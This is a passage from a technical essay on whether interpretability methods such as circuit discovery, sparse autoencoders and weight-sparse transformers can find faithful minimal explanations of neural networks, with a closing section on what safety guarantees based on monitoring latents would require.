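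The positive result also has limited practical use here. The number of measurements it requires grows like $k^4 \log n$. Ignoring constants and the noise level, that is about 60 million for 50 active latents out of 16,384, but Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions. The theorem guarantees only an accurate prediction, and its algorithm needn't return a sparse code or identify the active columns. The provable algorithms for learning dictionaries similarly depend on assumptions about how codes are distributed, and none of these results covers the selection problem.

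### What the failures of existing tools show

Adolfi and colleagues consider worst-case analysis a reasonable starting point because so little is known about the structure of trained networks. As evidence that this structure doesn't make good circuits easy to find, they point to experiments in which different discovery methods gave conflicting circuits, or circuits passed tests but then behaved differently from the model on new data.

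These experiments show that the tools are unreliable, but hardness isn't the only possible cause. The spam circuit with no hidden neurons was the correct solution to its search problem and still failed on ordinary mail. To attribute failures to hardness, we would need cases where a much better answer exists and good algorithms miss it. Nobody knows the smallest circuits in large language models, so we can't tell how close the tools' circuits are to that size. In small networks, Hadad and colleagues found that some circuits produced by greedy search were as small as their lower bound.

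Dictionary learning has a known correct answer for one language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. They allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, so each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known directions. They then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time.

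The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder has almost the same form as the layer it is trained to reproduce, so it could have matched that layer nearly perfectly, but it still missed many of the directions. Standard training can therefore fail to find a good sparse solution that exists in a trained network. A better algorithm might find it easily, so this result isn't evidence that the problem is formally hard.

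### Good answers that disagree

The third premise looks weak if only the circuit's size matters. If the smallest circuit has 50 parts and a tool finds one with 60, the larger circuit is about as easy to read. The theorems rule out a guarantee of coming this close in every network, but a heuristic might come this close in most. However, two circuits of similar size can have very different parts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, since different ways of doing the analysis can lead researchers to distinct circuits for the same behaviour.

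In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied the problem in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained multilayer perceptrons on logical functions such as XOR, then listed every possible circuit and kept those that always gave the right answer. One XOR network had 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they listed the consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

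A single neuron can be read as several different logic gates. Suppose it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any positive value as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "true", it computes AND. If we call those values "false" instead, we get NOR and NAND. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these readings, but usually not all.

Méloux and colleagues also started with a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network whose states matched the algorithm's steps. They found that several algorithms matched the same network, and that one algorithm could match it in several places.

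Interpretations that differ only in which values we call "true" are arguably the same explanation, so the larger count may exaggerate the disagreement. Relabelling can't explain the 85 circuits, though, because they are different subnetworks. We don't know how these numbers carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get only four answers right. A varied set of prompts is a much stricter test, but a language model also has vastly more circuits that might pass it.

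The search is easier when there are many good answers. Suppose an output depends on 100 latents in 50 separate pairs, and stays on as long as at least one latent from each pair remains. There are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, smallest sufficient sets. Greedy pruning finds one of them after 100 tests, whatever order it tests the latents in. But the order determines which latent it keeps from each pair, and two smallest sets chosen at random share half their latents on average. A researcher who found one set might call its 50 latents important and dismiss the other 50, although every latent has the same role.

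A better explanation would list the 50 pairs, because that list describes all the smallest sets at once. In this example the pairs are the minimal blocking sets, and we can find them by testing every pair of latents. In general, though, there can be exponentially many blocking sets. We could also reduce the number of competing circuits by testing them on more inputs and interventions, but this brings the problem closer to the global version, which is harder.

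### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also train networks that are more likely to have simple circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 with *weight-sparse* transformers, in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections.

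The researchers trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted text equally well.

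The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

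These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a given model size, making the weights sparser also made predictions worse, although larger models improved this trade-off. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the extra training computation as what is needed to be sure that the interactions between neurons are sparse.

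### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. But Drori also found that pruning could produce circuits for things the model didn't do. In one nonsense task, the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

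Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the training examples, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied on more than the opposite-gender rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender.

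Some nodes also changed their function after pruning. One node in a pruned circuit identified questions, but in the original model its activation didn't predict whether a sentence was a question. Removing most of a network changes the inputs to the rest. There are also so many possible circuits that some will give the right answers by accident. Searching for the smallest circuit can favour these accidental ones, so a search that finds smaller circuits could produce a worse explanation.

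Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also replaced removed activations with zero, which may be part of the problem. This gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the task of choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues had warned that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

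In the discussion of Drori's post, another researcher suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. A circuit that depends on the removed parts happening to cancel out would then fail the test. But testing every subset resembles the robustness problem, which is coNP-complete, so in practice the test has to use a sample of subsets or a heuristic adversary.

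Attribution graphs can have a similar fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a small logical network whose true mechanism was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. Its outputs matched the network's, but its circuit left out the intermediate steps.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to predict those places, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". They accepted a program only if restoring the weight where the program applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most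 25%, and the program applied to no more than half of the text.

The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose explanations held up reliably over ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the explanation | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
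| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large. It remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the explanations, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation. The method also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and it misses a weight if another can take its place.

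The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the original probability of the model's next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The loss in ability also seems modest. According to a formula fitted to 35 models, making the model about 2.3 times as wide offsets a cut from 64 to eight active neurons per layer. But these models are very small, and the test zeroes all neurons outside the circuit on a single prompt, so circuits could pass it by accident, as they did in Drori's experiments.

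### Whether sparse weights make the search tractable

No known theorem shows that sparse weights make it easy to find the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues considered limits on depth, weight size and several other properties, but not on the number of connections per neuron. Limiting this number isn't enough to make the problem easy. We can show this by adapting the museum guard problem, which stays NP-hard even when at most three corridors meet at any junction.

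We build the network as in the AND-of-ORs example, with a first-layer neuron of constant value 1 for each junction and a next-layer neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_i - z_j)$ for each corridor $(i, j)$. Later layers add the corridor values two at a time, and the output is on if the total is zero. Every neuron has at most two incoming and three outgoing connections. If the layers are 2,000 neurons wide, at most one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, as in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. But finding the fewest first-layer neurons that keep the output on is the same problem as placing the fewest guards. So unless P = NP, a small number of connections is not enough to guarantee that the search is tractable.

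Sparse connections do help with approximation in this network. We can pick any corridor without a guard, place guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. The corridors we pick never share a junction, so even the best solution needs a separate guard for each, and we use at most twice the minimum. When a corridor can have any number of possible guard positions, as in general set cover, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a fixed factor of the minimum unless P = NP.

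The arrangement of the connections can matter more than their number. If the corridors contain no loops, we can find the best solution one guard at a time. We start at a dead end, place a guard at the other end of its corridor, remove every corridor that guard can watch, and repeat. A network whose parts interact in a tree-like pattern could be easy to analyse. Gao and colleagues' training method limits the number of connections but doesn't prevent loops.

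### Clues and guarantees

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the explanation is for. If a researcher wants a hypothesis to test, the tool only needs to be right often enough to be worth using. For example, researchers could predict from the bracket circuit that long lists would confuse the model, and a few prompts were enough to check. It didn't matter whether a smaller circuit existed, and a wrong prediction would have led only to a failed experiment.

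A safety guarantee requires more than random tests like the one with 1,000 emails. A developer might want to show that a model never produces a certain harmful output unless a particular set of latents is active, so that monitoring those latents is enough. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures a day at a billion prompts a day. An attacker would also look for the prompts that fail, so the guarantee has to cover rare inputs as well as typical ones.

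This worst case differs from the one in the hardness theorems. The theorems concern algorithms that must work for every *network*, while a developer needs a proof that covers every relevant *input* to one network. NP-hardness doesn't rule out such a proof, and the developer can choose a network for which it is easier to find. Ladner and Althoff did something similar when they trained an autoencoder to have a smaller certified error.

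The proof also needn't identify the smallest set of latents. A larger set is acceptable if the developer can monitor all of it and show that everything outside it has too little effect to matter. Greenspan and colleagues hope to provide such bounds on what an explanation leaves out. Even a heuristic that often fails could suggest which latents to include, as long as a separate, reliable method checks the result. Existing verifiers can perform this check for small networks, but not yet for a whole language model.
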